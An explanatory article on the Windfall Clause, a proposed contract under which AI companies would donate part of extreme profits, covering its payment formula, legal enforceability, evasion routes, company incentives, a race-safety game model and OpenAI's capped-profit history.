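# The Windfall Clause and the Windfall Trust: proposals for sharing extreme AI profits, and the people behind them

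## The 2020 proposal and how the payment is calculated

The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract in which an AI company promises to donate part of its profits if they ever become extremely large. The company would make the promise before anyone knew whether any firm would earn that much, or which one. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020), by six researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, develops the idea with a payment formula, a legal defence and three sketches of how to spend the money. One sketch is called the Windfall Trust, which is now also the name of a nonprofit that advises governments on the economic effects of AI.

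*The Windfall Clause* defines profits as yearly income before income tax, and windfall profits as those of roughly 1% or more of gross world product (GWP), the total value of what the world economy produces in a year. Its authors found no company in history that had earned that much. They thought such a windfall was unlikely, but likely enough to plan for.

### The problem the authors had in mind

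O'Keefe and colleagues wrote about a future in which AI replaces much human labour while a few companies collect the gains. They wrote that whether machines push wages down depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily employers can swap one input for another. If it is below 1, automated work and human work complement each other, and wages rise as automation spreads. If it is above 1, employers replace workers with machines, and the share of income that goes to wages falls. Earlier machines left people other work to move into, but an AI that could do nearly every task might not. They therefore worried about "unemployability" as well as unemployment, meaning that some people would have no work because machines outperformed them at every productive task, whatever their skill or effort. Poorer countries could also lose the chance to industrialise by offering cheap labour.

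Experts disagreed about how AI would affect jobs. The case for the clause required only a real chance of lasting unemployment, not a forecast of it, because a company that promises to share windfall profits gives up little if those profits never come.

Concentrated wealth would be a problem even if jobs were plentiful. Automation can move income from wages to the owners of capital, who are few. AI may also favour very large firms, because a system trained in one field can help in a neighbouring one, so a company gains by holding data for several fields. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that each industry might instead get its own monopoly if skills transfer badly between fields, and that algorithms that need less data would weaken the advantage of the firms that hold the most. But they expected harm if one or a few firms did come to dominate. A dollar does less good for a rich shareholder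 than for a poor person, extreme inequality can bring unrest, and a small group of shareholders might gain lasting influence over politics. Ordinary taxes would mainly help the citizens of the country that levied them, which is one reason the authors wanted a promise with worldwide reach.

They also wanted the argument over who gets what to happen while circumstances were calm, before some actors became very rich and others resentful. *FHI Report*, the online post that announced the work, states another motive more starkly than the report does. According to the post, much research on AI risk concerned human extinction, but an advanced AI that spared humanity could still spoil the long-term future if it mainly served its developer's shareholders.

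The idea is usually traced to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who mentioned it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the book when they introduce the Clause, and they thank Bostrom for comments. Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel, Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe wrote the report. Its funding came from the Open Philanthropy Project, the European Research Council, the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and OpenAI.

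A note in the report discloses that OpenAI employed O'Keefe, the lead author, by the time it came out. OpenAI also helped pay for the work and might one day sign the Clause. These ties have no bearing on how the payment is calculated. They matter more for the claim that signing would be good for companies, which an AI company has its own reasons to welcome or resist. The authors were "not very confident" that the Clause ought to be adopted, all things considered, and asked for further study.

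### The windfall function

O'Keefe and colleagues use a formula they call the windfall function to calculate how much a company owes from its profits. The function works like a progressive income tax. It divides profits into brackets by their size relative to GWP, and each bracket has a marginal rate that applies only to the profits inside it. The first two columns of the table below give the brackets and rates, and the other two are calculated from them.

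| Profits as a share of GWP | Marginal rate | Total payment at the top of the bracket | Payment as a share of all profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | nothing | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% of GWP | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 1.809% of GWP | 18.1% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 46.809% of GWP | 46.8% |

For a company in the 20% bracket whose profits are *s* percent of GWP, the payment as a percentage of GWP is 0.009 + 0.2 × (*s* − 1). If profits are 2% of GWP, the company owes nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% of the next 0.9% (0.009% of GWP), and 20% of the last 1% (0.2% of GWP). The total is 0.209% of GWP, or about a tenth of the company's profits.

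The other example in *The Windfall Clause* uses dollars. A company earns $5 trillion from AI in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The gross world product figure is an OECD forecast, while the profit figure was chosen only for ease of illustration.

- On the first $268 billion of profits the company owes nothing.
- On the next $2.412 trillion it owes 1%, or $24.12 billion.
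- On the remaining $2.32 trillion it owes 20%, or $464 billion.

The payment comes to $488.12 billion for the year. *The Windfall Clause* compares this with the estimated $428 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2018.

Nearly all of that sum comes from the profits above 1% of GWP, so the payment depends heavily on the size of the world economy. The authors acknowledge that the OECD forecast may leave out the growth that advanced AI would bring. If AI doubled GWP to $536 trillion, the same $5 trillion would fall just short of 1%, and the company would owe $44.64 billion, less than a tenth as much. If five companies instead split the $5 trillion equally in the $268 trillion economy, they would together owe $36.6 billion. The function collects large sums only when a single company's profits are a very large share of world output. That fits the authors' concern with concentration, but the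 Clause would do little if half a dozen AI companies grew rich and many people lost their jobs.

### What the six requirements rule out

O'Keefe and colleagues offered these brackets as a proof of concept, not a firm proposal. They put more weight on six requirements that any windfall function should meet, each of which excludes some simpler or more tempting design.

To be transparent, the formula must leave no room for argument. A company's financial statements supply the profits, and a designated body such as the World Bank would supply the GWP estimate, so outsiders can check the amount owed. Clear terms also make a contract easier to enforce. *The Windfall Clause* considers replacing the brackets with a smoothly rising rate, but suggests that people might find it harder to follow.

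A fixed dollar threshold would be simpler still, but it would not meet the paper's requirement of "scale-sensitivity". A profit that looks astonishing today might be unremarkable in a much larger economy, and advanced AI might bring very fast growth. Measuring profits against GWP reserves the heavy payments for companies that are enormous relative to the rest of the economy.

The size of the payment has to balance two requirements, adequacy and competitiveness. To be adequate, it must be large enough to make a difference to the problems that motivate the Clause. To keep signatories (companies that have agreed to the Clause) competitive, it must leave them enough to invest to keep up with rivals that never signed. The 2020 proposal's compromise was a 20% rate on windfall profits, just below the US corporate tax rate of 21%. Signatories would owe this in addition to ordinary tax.

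Whether this is light enough is open to dispute. In the comments under *FHI Report*, a former equity analyst writing as Larks considered an investment that returns 20% before tax. After corporate tax of about 25% and a Clause payment of about 50%, the return would be 5%, too little for most investors, so the company would drop the project and society would lose whatever it might have produced. The 50% rate applies only above 10% of GWP, a level that the authors themselves found hard to imagine any company reaching. At the 20% rate, the same project would return 11%, but a rival outside the Clause would keep 15%, a large enough gap to influence where investors put their money. The post's author granted that the Clause would discourage innovation somewhat but thought its benefits probably outweighed the loss.

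The remaining requirements concern the shape of the schedule. Incentive alignment requires that a company never keep less by earning more. If GWP were $100 trillion and a rule took 20% of *all* profits once they passed 1% of GWP, a company that earned $1.01 trillion would pay $202 billion and keep $808 billion. It would keep far more if it held its profits down to $990 billion, perhaps by buying equipment it did not need. Under the proposal's marginal rates, earning more always leaves the company with more. It would keep about $981 billion of the lower profit and $999 billion of the higher one.

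The 1% rate starts at 0.1% of GWP, well below the level that *The Windfall Clause* considers a windfall. The paper calls this early stage pre-windfall commitment, and it avoids a contract that sits unused for decades and then suddenly requires hundreds of billions of dollars. The rate is modest, since a typical company in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US firms by revenue, already gives about 1% of its pre-tax earnings to charity. Small early payments would get the company used to complying. They would also be evidence that it meant to be bound, if it later denied this in court, and would push the distributor, the body that receives the money, to settle its procedures while the stakes are low.

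The 2020 proposal leaves other designs open. One would base the payment on a company's stock market value, which managers can hardly push down without angering shareholders. But a company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit. Another would set lower obligations for companies that are more likely to earn a windfall, since the same promise costs them more in expectation.

### Where company profits stand now

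O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that in 2018 only one company, the state-owned oil company Saudi Aramco, had passed the 0.1% threshold. GWP was $85.8 trillion that year, so the threshold was $85.8 billion. Aramco earned about $111 billion, or 0.129% of GWP. Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned $59.5 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues also wrote that no firm yet earned enough to owe anything, but under their own brackets Aramco would have owed 1% of the roughly $25 billion above the threshold, or about $250 million.

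Technology companies have since caught up. Microsoft (2026) reported pre-tax income of $165.9 billion for the year to June 2026, and NVIDIA (2026), which makes most of its money from chips for AI data centres, reported $141.5 billion for the year to January 2026. Apple's pre-tax income was $123.1 billion in the first nine months of its fiscal year, according to its *Q3 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026). Adding its fourth-quarter operating income of $35.6 billion, reported in Xinhua's *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4* (2026), gives about $158.7 billion for the year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made $132.2 billion after tax in 2025, according to the business outlet Verdict, so its pre-tax income was higher.

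The amount each company would owe if it had signed depends on GWP. The table uses a round figure of $120 trillion, about 40% more than in 2018, so the 0.1% threshold is $120 billion.

| Company | Fiscal year ending | Pre-tax profit | Share of GWP | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | June 2026 | $165.9 billion | 0.138% | $459 million |
| Apple | September 2026 | about $158.7 billion | 0.132% | about $387 million |
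| NVIDIA | January 2026 | $141.5 billion | 0.118% | $215 million |
| Alphabet | December 2025 | over $132.2 billion | over 0.110% | over $122 million |

Each further $10 trillion of GWP would reduce each company's payment by $100 million. Microsoft would owe nothing only if GWP were above $165.9 trillion, nearly double its 2018 level. NVIDIA's entry is probably now too low, because the company earned $50.4 billion before tax in the last quarter of that fiscal year. Four such quarters would bring its payment to about $800 million.

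At least four technology companies would therefore owe something today, but the sums would be small. Microsoft's payment would be less than 0.3% of its profits. The authors wanted companies to make practice payments like these well before any windfall. The 20% rate would begin at profits of $1.2 trillion, about seven times Microsoft's. Even Apple's record yearly revenue, which Apple (2026) put at $479 billion, is less than half of that.

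The profits in the table also don't all come from AI. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a short conference paper with the same brackets, describes a windfall as profits that a firm could not earn without transformative breakthroughs in AI. But the formula depends only on the size of the profits, whatever their source. Half of Apple's revenue in its latest quarter, for example, came from iPhones. A rule that counted only AI profits would match the purpose better, but accountants would have to decide which earnings AI had produced, and the bill would no longer be easy to check.

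Pre-tax income also includes gains on investments, such as stakes in other AI companies. NVIDIA recorded $8.9 billion of gains on its shareholdings during the year. Microsoft recorded a net gain of about $5 billion from its investments in OpenAI, after a net loss of $3.6 billion the year before. It also recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic in the latest quarter. A company's payment could therefore rise because an AI developer it has invested in became more valuable, even if that developer owes nothing itself.

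Those entries measure Microsoft's holdings and do not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic makes money. Under the brackets, with GWP at $120 trillion, either developer would owe nothing until its own pre-tax profits passed $120 billion a year, more than half of NVIDIA's revenue in the year to January 2026. It would reach the 20% rate at $1.2 trillion a year.

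## Whether the promise would be legal and enforceable

A legal doubt delayed the Windfall Clause for years. Company directors have a fiduciary duty to act in the company's interest, and promising to give away a fifth of the largest profits in history looks like a breach of it. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, O'Keefe recalled that people at the Future of Humanity Institute had liked the idea but had not pursued it because of this doubt. O'Keefe researched the question there as an intern in the summer of 2018 and concluded that signing should be lawful. It is harder to determine whether anyone could force a signatory to pay.

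### Whether directors may sign

O'Keefe and colleagues rely mainly on the law of Delaware, where a large share of major US companies are incorporated. Delaware lets companies give to charity if the directors do so in the company's interest. Under the business judgment rule, courts generally defer to directors who were informed, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the decision, even if they expected only a vague benefit such as goodwill. For gifts, Delaware courts also consider whether the amount is reasonable. They use the federal tax code as a guide, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income in a year.

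Only one Delaware case bears directly on how large a company's gift can be. Shareholders objected to their company paying for a museum to house the chief executive's own art collection. Estimates of the gift ranged from 7% to 17% of the company's net income. In 1990 and 1991, the courts approved a settlement that let the gift stand, without choosing between the estimates. This is a weaker precedent than a decision on the claims after a trial. Still, O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern US case in which a court had struck down a company's gift.

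A windfall payment could exceed 10% of income, but *The Windfall Clause* argues that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost at signing, meaning the size of the payments multiplied by their probability and discounted for delay. It cites a 2007 Delaware decision about Tyson Foods, which had promised benefits to a consultant's wife. The judge wrote that the relevant cost was the risk the company took on when it made the contract, not the sum it later paid.

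Their main analogy is with stock options, which give the holder a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. In 2005 Facebook, which had been worth about $100 million earlier that year, granted Mark Zuckerberg options on 120 million shares at six cents each. He used them in 2012 and 2013 and gained over $5.3 billion before tax. The grant looks extremely generous in hindsight, but it is generally considered lawful.

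The analogy supports the point about timing. If Facebook had granted the same options in 2012, when its shares traded at $34, they would have been worth about $4 billion that day. But the analogy does little to show that a windfall payment is good for shareholders, because Facebook was paying its chief executive, who could profit only by raising the share price, while a signatory would be paying strangers and getting only goodwill in return. O'Keefe and colleagues also write that the options technically had a fair market value of zero when granted, because the exercise price equalled the share price. That is a mistake, since such an option has value because its holder gains if the shares rise and loses nothing if they fall. A Windfall Clause likewise has a cost on the day it is signed, and the legal argument depends on how large that cost is.

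### The expected cost

To estimate that cost, O'Keefe and colleagues took their example of a company that owes $488.12 billion in 2060. They supposed that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching that position, and that it would then owe the same amount every year forever. They discounted the payments at 10% a year, roughly the cost of capital for internet software companies, and got $649 million. The largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million, so the promise would cost about 60% more than a gift that a real company had made. (All these sums are in 2010 dollars.)

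The calculation multiplies each payment by 0.9 for every year of delay, which is not the standard method. At a 10% return, $100 today grows to $110 in a year, so $110 due next year costs $100 now. That is $110 divided by 1.1, while multiplying by 0.9 gives $99. The gap is small for one year but compounds over 41. If *p* is the chance of a windfall and *T* the number of years until the first payment, the standard formula is:

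expected cost = *p* × $488.12 billion ÷ (0.1 × 1.1^(*T* − 1))

| Chance of a windfall | Years to first payment | Method | Expected cost at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 | multiply by 0.9 | $649 million |
| 1% | 41 | divide by 1.1 | $1.08 billion |
| 10% | 41 | divide by 1.1 | $10.8 billion |
| 1% | 10 | divide by 1.1 | $20.7 billion |
| 10% | 10 | divide by 1.1 | $207 billion |

A court would probably not object to the corrected figure of $1.08 billion, even though it is 2.6 times Gilead's gift. That figure is the cost of the promise for all time, while Gilead gave its money in a single year. Even adjusted for inflation, it is only about 1% of Microsoft's latest yearly profit.

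The assumptions about probability and timing matter far more. O'Keefe and colleagues chose 2060 because AI researchers surveyed in the 2010s had guessed that machines would outperform people at all economically relevant tasks by about then. If a company today has a 10% chance of a windfall and would start paying in ten years, the expected cost is $207 billion, more than Microsoft's whole pre-tax profit for the year. Directors could no longer defend the promise as cheap, and would need a rational case that goodwill, easier hiring and gentler treatment by governments were worth a comparable sum. O'Keefe and colleagues accept the principle, writing that merely agreeing to the Clause would not breach directors' duties "unless windfall profits were imminent".

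A company signing now might do better to defend the promise by comparing each payment with that year's profits, since this defence does not depend on the windfall being unlikely. A payment of $488.12 billion is 9.8% of a $5 trillion profit, which is within the tax guideline. Under the 2020 brackets, the payment passes 10% of profits only when profits exceed about 1.9% of GWP, and it passes 17%, the highest estimate in the museum case, at about 6.4% of GWP. Capping payments at 10% of profits would keep them near the guideline but collect less from the largest profits. However, a court might instead compare the promise with the company's income at signing. A developer that is still losing money has no taxable income, so no payment would fall within the guideline.

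Some developers have also changed their legal form since 2020. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI completed its conversion to a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit, so they have more freedom than directors of an ordinary company to make a costly promise.

The promise may face even fewer legal obstacles in other countries. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a post by a law student who shelved the project in 2023, found that directors' duties in English law posed no problem for it. Chinese company law requires firms to "bear social responsibilities", although courts do not enforce that provision.

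### What would make it binding

A contract normally needs consideration, meaning something each side gives in exchange, though the two sides need not give equal value. The distributor could provide it by promising to publicise the company's giving or to set up programmes that spend the money.

If the distributor promised nothing in return, O'Keefe and colleagues would rely on promissory estoppel. Under this doctrine, a court enforces a promise if others could be expected to act on it, they did so, and only enforcement would avoid injustice. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US law, pledges to charity are binding even without proof that anyone relied on them. Courts in California and New York still require some reliance, but setting up a body to receive the money should be enough.

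Relying on a pledge with nothing given in return would still be risky, because a court may limit the award to what the distributor spent in reliance on it. The authors cite cases in which courts enforced promises in full, including one where the promise was for $2,000 and the reliance came to $1,505. But a distributor that had spent a few million dollars on staff would be asking for hundreds of billions. Drafters lose little by having the distributor give something real in return.

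Shareholders who opposed the Clause would have to sue early. Delaware courts usually allow about three years for a claim that directors breached their duty, counted from signing rather than from the first large payment. In *Kahn v. Seaboard* (1993), the plaintiffs had sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract from 1986, arguing that each year of performance was a new wrong. The court disagreed because payments under an existing contract are obligations. A company that signed the Clause in 2027 could therefore expect to be fairly safe from such suits after 2030.

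Courts are also reluctant to cancel an innocent party's rights, which would make a late challenge harder. In 2012 a Delaware judge thought that shareholders of the energy company El Paso would probably win their claim over its sale to Kinder Morgan, but refused to rewrite the merger agreement because Kinder Morgan had never accepted the new terms. In the Revlon takeover case of the 1980s, however, a court blocked a friendly bidder's contractual rights, apparently because the bidder had helped to shut out a rival. A distributor created by the signatory's own executives might have trouble showing that it was an innocent party.

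### Who would sue, and for how much

The distributor would normally be the one to sue, as the other party to the contract. Once the company had reported windfall profits, the claim should be simple, because the accounts and the formula give the amount owed. It is less clear that the distributor would want to sue. A commenter on the forum post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* knew of no company that had set up a legally binding trust for this purpose, and expected managers to have great discretion over the make-up of any such trust.

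If a friendly distributor agreed to cut the main rate from 20% to 2%, contract law alone would not prevent the change, because the parties to a contract can generally amend it by mutual consent. The distributor's managers might be breaching their duties to the charity, but usually only a state attorney general can sue over that, and has little incentive to. For one of their model funds, O'Keefe and colleagues borrow a solution from a law review article by Geoffrey Manne. The charity's founding documents would give an outside body the right to monitor the managers and sue them.

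The contract could also require a neutral third party to approve any change. The 2020 proposal already includes a similar mechanism for taxes. If a government taxed windfalls heavily, the signatory could ask an independent body to decide whether the tax should replace some of its obligation. The proposal cites O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* (2019) for this mechanism, a work on legal tools for agreements that must last through great change.

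A company might also break its promise before any windfall, for example by disposing of technology that was about to earn one. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, another post by the same law student, argues that English courts could then provide little remedy. They award damages to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. If the loss depends on future events, they estimate the chances but ignore anything that is only "remote speculation". A judge who thought it outlandish that one company would soon earn 1% of world output might award nothing. The contract could leave the valuation to a panel of experts, but the company would press for sceptics on the panel.

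Damages are also unlikely to exceed what the company promised to pay. If the company had a 40% chance of winning in court, breaking the contract would reduce its expected bill by 40%, before counting legal fees and the harm to its reputation. The post calls this "efficient breach" and concludes that a rational company would usually default. That conclusion is too strong for payments already due on reported profits, where the company would have little chance of winning, but it is more convincing for an early breach, when the distributor would have to prove a forecast of future profits.

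### Ways out of the promise

In their 2019 conference paper, O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that careful drafting could reduce evasion but might not eliminate it. The longer report covers three ways a company might try to escape the promise.

A signatory might assign its profits to a related company that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would have the parent company sign and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earned them. Accounting rules already require a parent to include the earnings of companies in which it holds a majority. Their approach works for a corporate group, but not if the same people own two companies directly, with no parent above them.

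**Early dividends.** A signatory might pay its profits out to shareholders before the distributor could collect. Delaware law allows dividends only from what remains after a company's debts, which would include money owed under the Clause. The law makes a narrow exception for dividends paid from recent profits, but the contract could close it. A dividend would not reduce the amount owed, which depends on profits, but it could leave the company without the cash to pay.

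A signatory might sell its most valuable systems to a company outside the Clause. The authors argue that this would not help shareholders, because the sale price would also count as profit. Suppose the systems would bring in profits worth $5 trillion today, of which the Clause would take $1 trillion and shareholders would keep $4 trillion. If the company sold the systems for $4.5 trillion, the Clause would take a fifth of that and leave shareholders only $3.6 trillion. The company should therefore refuse any offer below $5 trillion, and at that price the distributor would still receive $1 trillion.

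The reply assumes that the sellers give up the systems for a full price in cash. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* describes a different kind of sale. A major shareholder privately believes that one business unit will soon earn a windfall, and pushes the company to sell it to a second firm in exchange for that firm's shares. The company then gives those shares to its own shareholders. The price can be low because few others expect the windfall. The shareholders still own part of the unit through the second firm. If the buyer acted in good faith, a court would not undo the sale.

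The reply also fails if shareholders sell the whole company. The buyer pays them directly, so the company records no profit and owes nothing on the sale. The company would still have to honour the Clause under its new owner, so a buyer who meant to leave the business as it was would pay less for it. But a buyer who had not signed could develop the next generation of systems in another subsidiary and let the old company decline. The contract could require any new owner to accept the Clause, but that would lower the price of the shares and give shareholders another reason to oppose signing.

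Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Even if a signatory sold nothing, its staff could likewise leave and start a company that had not made the promise. The law protects a former employer's trade secrets, but not the general skill of its researchers. Investors would have more reason to back such a company as the windfall came closer. This is the most serious gap, because no contract with the old company can bind the new one.

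If every developer signed, the founders would gain less by leaving, though they could still decline to sign for their new company. But *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that the UK competition authority might treat widely publicised adoption as collusion, which would void the agreements and expose the companies to fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The author thinks this unlikely, but advises signatories not to advertise that they have signed. That advice conflicts with the Delaware argument, in which the company gains goodwill because people know about its promise. Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua, who have also written on the Clause and competition law, reached slightly different conclusions.

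A signatory may be able to avoid paying without moving its business. Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust who shares the Clause's aims, objects in *The Missing Institution* that "Profits are pliable" and that companies can shift, hide or reinvest them to put off reaching a threshold indefinitely. She is right about the formula. Spending on research and staff pay lowers reported profit, and a company with profits just above 1% of GWP would owe 20 cents less under the Clause for each further dollar it spent. The saving is too small to justify waste, but it favours spending that is worth making anyway or that goes to insiders, and both are likely in a fast-growing company whose founders draw large pay. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to let signatories reinvest prudently and left the accounting rules for later.

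Yelizarova suggests taking shares in AI companies instead, since a shareholder has a legal claim on future value that is harder to evade. The law student also favours a promise of shares, because an English court is more likely to order a company to hand over a unique class of shares than to make it pay money it promised. The 2020 report also lists shares as a variant. A distributor with shares would receive part of the price if someone bought the company, and would keep its stake even if the company reported low profits. But shares would not help if the staff left. Yelizarova also notes that public bodies would have to acquire them before anyone knows which firms will profit most.

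### A company richer than the courts can manage

All of this assumes the company would obey a judgment. A yearly profit of $5 trillion is more than the US federal government spent in 2019. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company this rich might outspend any opponent, find unforeseen loopholes, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. It might also have better AI than anyone who sued it.

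*The Windfall Clause* suggests choosing courts with wide reach and a good record of enforcement, making the signatory pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor shares in the company and access to any AI that could help the signatory in court. These terms would help against a company that fights hard within the law, but would do little against one that ignores it, since the distributor would need a court to enforce them too. Such a company could also refuse to pay taxes, although a government, unlike a charity, has police and regulators. The paper concedes that the contract cannot guarantee the survival of the rule of law.

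## Whether AI companies would sign, and what they have pledged instead

A Windfall Clause is voluntary, so it would achieve nothing if companies refused to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues expected signing to benefit a company on balance, but called this an empirical prediction that might prove wrong. No AI company appears to have signed one. Several have made other pledges instead, mostly of shares.

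### Reasons to sign

The 2020 report's reasons for companies to sign come from research on corporate charity. Customers may prefer a company that has promised to share its gains. Some studies find that companies that spend more on social causes also perform better financially, though this could be because profitable companies have more to give. The promise would have to look credible to earn any goodwill, so weak enforcement would reduce the commercial benefit of signing.

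Recruitment may matter more, because few people can do leading AI research and companies compete hard for them. Researchers at Google and Microsoft had already protested against controversial uses of AI, and O'Keefe and colleagues infer that many researchers would rather work for a responsible employer. They cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. But the study compared general reputations, and a single pledge would probably affect wages much less. AI researchers are also often paid partly in shares, and a Clause would make those shares less valuable.

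Signing could also lower the risk that governments tax a company heavily, regulate it harshly or seize its assets. A foreign government would have less reason to seize the local business of a company that had promised its citizens a share of any windfall, and other countries that expected money would object if it did. *The Windfall Clause* adds that if many people had lost their jobs, a company that earned a windfall without a Clause would face strong pressure for taxes, which might cost it more than the Clause. To the extent that the Clause replaced such a tax, the company would gain goodwill at no extra cost. But no government would be a party to the contract, so the company would be relying on politicians' restraint.

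Companies would start to receive these benefits on signing, while the large payments might be decades away. That advantage shrinks as a windfall gets closer. In the Future of Life Institute interview, O'Keefe warned that "the clock is ticking" because the promise becomes more expensive every year. In the earlier worked example, assuming a more likely and earlier windfall raised the expected cost from about $1 billion to $207 billion.

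The companies most willing to sign are therefore those least likely to owe anything, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to collect the money. O'Keefe and colleagues mention this pattern to reassure companies that signing need not look like a boast about future profits, since a rational observer would conclude that no windfall was near.

### Objections

Investors might move their money to companies that had not signed, which could offer higher returns. The more public-spirited companies would then fall behind in the race to build advanced AI. O'Keefe and colleagues called this a valid concern and suggested that signatories could pay in shares instead of cash. A company could then raise money by selling preferred shares, with a claim on profits ahead of the distributor's. This would protect new investors, but the cost would fall on existing shareholders, whose directors must agree to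 the Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that if a Clause unavoidably created perverse incentives, "it may not be a project worth pursuing".

Another objection is that a company might behave worse after signing. People who have done something good sometimes feel freer to behave badly, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. A company might also use its pledge as political cover. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that many policies are worth pursuing despite this risk, and O'Keefe thought it implausible that the effect would outweigh the benefits of an enforceable promise. This reply is in tension with the argument about political risk, because a company that can use its pledge to persuade a government to drop a damaging tax can also use it to argue against a useful safety rule.

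The forum post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that a company's managers would in practice control the donated money. A chief executive who owns a small part of the company would gain the power to direct a vast charitable fund, and therefore have more reason to win the race quickly. An independent distributor would remove that motive, and O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to protect the distributor from improper influence. But they also wanted a plan that companies would accept, and O'Keefe expected companies to help design it. Giving a company more say over the money would make the company easier to persuade but would also strengthen the post's objection.

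### A model of the race

Bova, Müller and Harack used a game-theory model to reach the opposite conclusion in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). They built on an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which companies race to develop transformative AI first. They found that a Clause could make the race safer and leave every company better off.

Each company has a capability, which is how fast it could work without any precautions, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the company with the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing one. If there is a disaster, every company gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much a company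 minds a rival's victory, from 0 (as good as its own) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

Suppose that enmity, *e*, is 0.5 and the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than the runner-up's. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the runner-up can win only by going below 0.2, which would give it a payoff just under 0.2. Staying behind gives it 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up would do better by lowering its own safety enough to win. The leader therefore chooses 0.4. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a narrow lead or high enmity makes the race more dangerous.

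Under a Clause, the winner donates a fraction *τ* of its prize. Every company, including the losers, gets some value from the good causes that receive the money. Donation enmity, written here as *d*, measures how far that value falls short of winning. At 0, a company likes the donations as much as keeping the prize itself, and at 1 it considers them no better than a disaster. If no disaster happens, the payoffs are:

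- for the winner, (1 − *τ*) + *τ*(1 − *d*)
- for each loser, (1 − *τ*)(1 − *e*) + *τ*(1 − *d*)

Winning is worth (1 − *τ*)*e* more than losing, so a larger pledge narrows the gap. If the winner gives everything away, winning and losing are worth the same. No company then gains by cutting corners on safety, the winner can be fully safe, and every company gets 1 − *d* for certain. A company is better off joining if this is more than it could expect from the race without a Clause.

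The table applies Bova and colleagues' formulas to races of different sizes, with enmity set at 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| Number of companies | Chance of disaster without a Clause | Expected payoff without a Clause | Highest donation enmity at which joining pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.19 | 0.81 |

With more companies, the leader is usually less far ahead and has to take more risks. Each company can expect to gain less from the race, so it will accept a Clause it likes less. With five or ten companies, a company may join even if it would rather a rival won the prize than have it donated. Bova and colleagues found that higher enmity also makes companies more willing to join, for the same reason.

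They also considered a Clause that companies agree on after learning who is ahead. The leader in the earlier example had a safety level of 0.4, so its expected payoff was 0.4. If its donation enmity is 0.2, a pledge of about 65% of the prize would let it be fully safe and raise its payoff to 0.87. But a leader so far ahead that it could be fully safe without a pledge would only lose by signing. This fits O'Keefe's warning that a company with a clear prospect of a windfall will be hard to persuade.

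The result depends heavily on the rule that the Clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. Under this rule, no company can stay out while the others are bound, but a single refusal cancels the arrangement. The result also depends on the model's assumptions that a disaster hurts all companies equally and that no company can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. A company that trusted its own safety work, or expected a disaster to fall mainly on others, would have less reason to join.

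Joining also benefits a company only if it places some value on the donations. To an investor who cares only about returns, money given away is worth no more than money lost in a disaster, so donation enmity is 1 and joining is never worthwhile. O'Keefe raised a related doubt when the interviewer suggested that companies might want a Clause as protection against a rival's victory: under corporate law, companies are generally expected to be risk-neutral, and investors can diversify on their own.

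The pledges in the model are also much larger than those in the 2020 proposal, under which a company earning 10% of GWP would owe about 18% of its profits. In the two-company race with a donation enmity of 0.2, a pledge of that size lowers the chance of disaster only from 23% to 20%. The model also assumes that the winner pays. Companies have little reason to withdraw during the race, when the Clause still protects them from disaster, but a winner that already has its profits would gain by breaking its promise.

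### What companies have pledged

OpenAI came closest to a Windfall Clause by limiting investors' returns. When it created a for-profit company in 2019, it capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Profits above the caps would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. O'Keefe, who worked at OpenAI by 2020, called the structure "similar in many ways to the Windfall Clause".

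OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' returns when it became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and investors now hold ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. When OpenAI sells new shares to investors, the foundation's percentage falls unless the foundation gets more shares too.

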